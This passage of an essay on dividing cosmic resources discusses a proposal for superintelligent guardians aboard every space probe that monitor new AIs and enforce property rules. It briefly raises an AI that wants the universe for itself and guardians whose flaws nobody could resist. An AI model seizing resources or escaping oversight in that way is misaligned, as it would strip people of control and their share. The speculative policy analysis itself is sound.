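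Lermen's thought experiment is an equally strong objection to hypothetical trade, since an AI that wants the universe for itself won't carry out a fair exchange on our behalf either. Both specifications assume that someone has solved alignment. If a small committee controls the AI, everyone else keeps their equal share only as long as the committee allows it. The committee could also override a computed allocation, but it might find it harder to take a galaxy from someone who holds public title to that galaxy and has already begun to use it.

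### A guardian on every probe

Even a trustworthy government would struggle to protect property over such distances. If someone conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, and they may then prefer to strengthen their own defences. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes up an idea from the supplement to *AI 2040*, which is to send the enforcement along with the settlers:

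1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent guardian.
2. The guardian keeps a decisive military advantage in the colony, and monitors heavy industry and the creation of new AIs to make sure it never loses it.
3. It lets no further probe leave without a copy of the guardian on board.
4. It prevents a short list of acts, such as seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical suffering or risking the destruction of the universe.
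5. It may also enforce contracts that people choose to register with it, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods.

The contracts make it safer to trade over long distances. Suppose Earl lives on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running hedonium probably look much the same as computers running Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl might not find out until two million years later, after keeping his side of the bargain the whole time. A guardian in Andromeda could check at once. Without one, people would be wise to trade only with neighbours.

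Forethought acknowledges that a bad code of rules could last forever, and that a flaw in the guardians could be disastrous because nobody would be strong enough to resist them. Using many different designs reduces some risks and increases others. If each design has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, that is also the chance of total failure when a single design is used everywhere. With a thousand independent designs, total failure is practically impossible, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails. Using many designs is therefore much safer when a failure ruins only one region, but much more dangerous when one rogue colony could destroy everything.

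The guardians would also have to watch people closely. Forethought says it would probably oppose the guardians without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests they could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, though nothing would then prevent a colony from torturing its own inhabitants.

If every star system has a guardian, trade carried out by people needs an AI about as powerful as one that would carry out a computed plan, but the AI decides less. A guardian that stops Ben from invading Ana's galaxy doesn't need to know what either of them would want after a thousand years of reflection, so being wrong about that wouldn't harm them. Its rules still have to be right. Forethought would let legitimate authorities, such as a vote of everyone, update them, but news of a vote on Earth would take about 2.5 million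 years to reach Andromeda. Until then, owners there would live under the rules their first probe carried.
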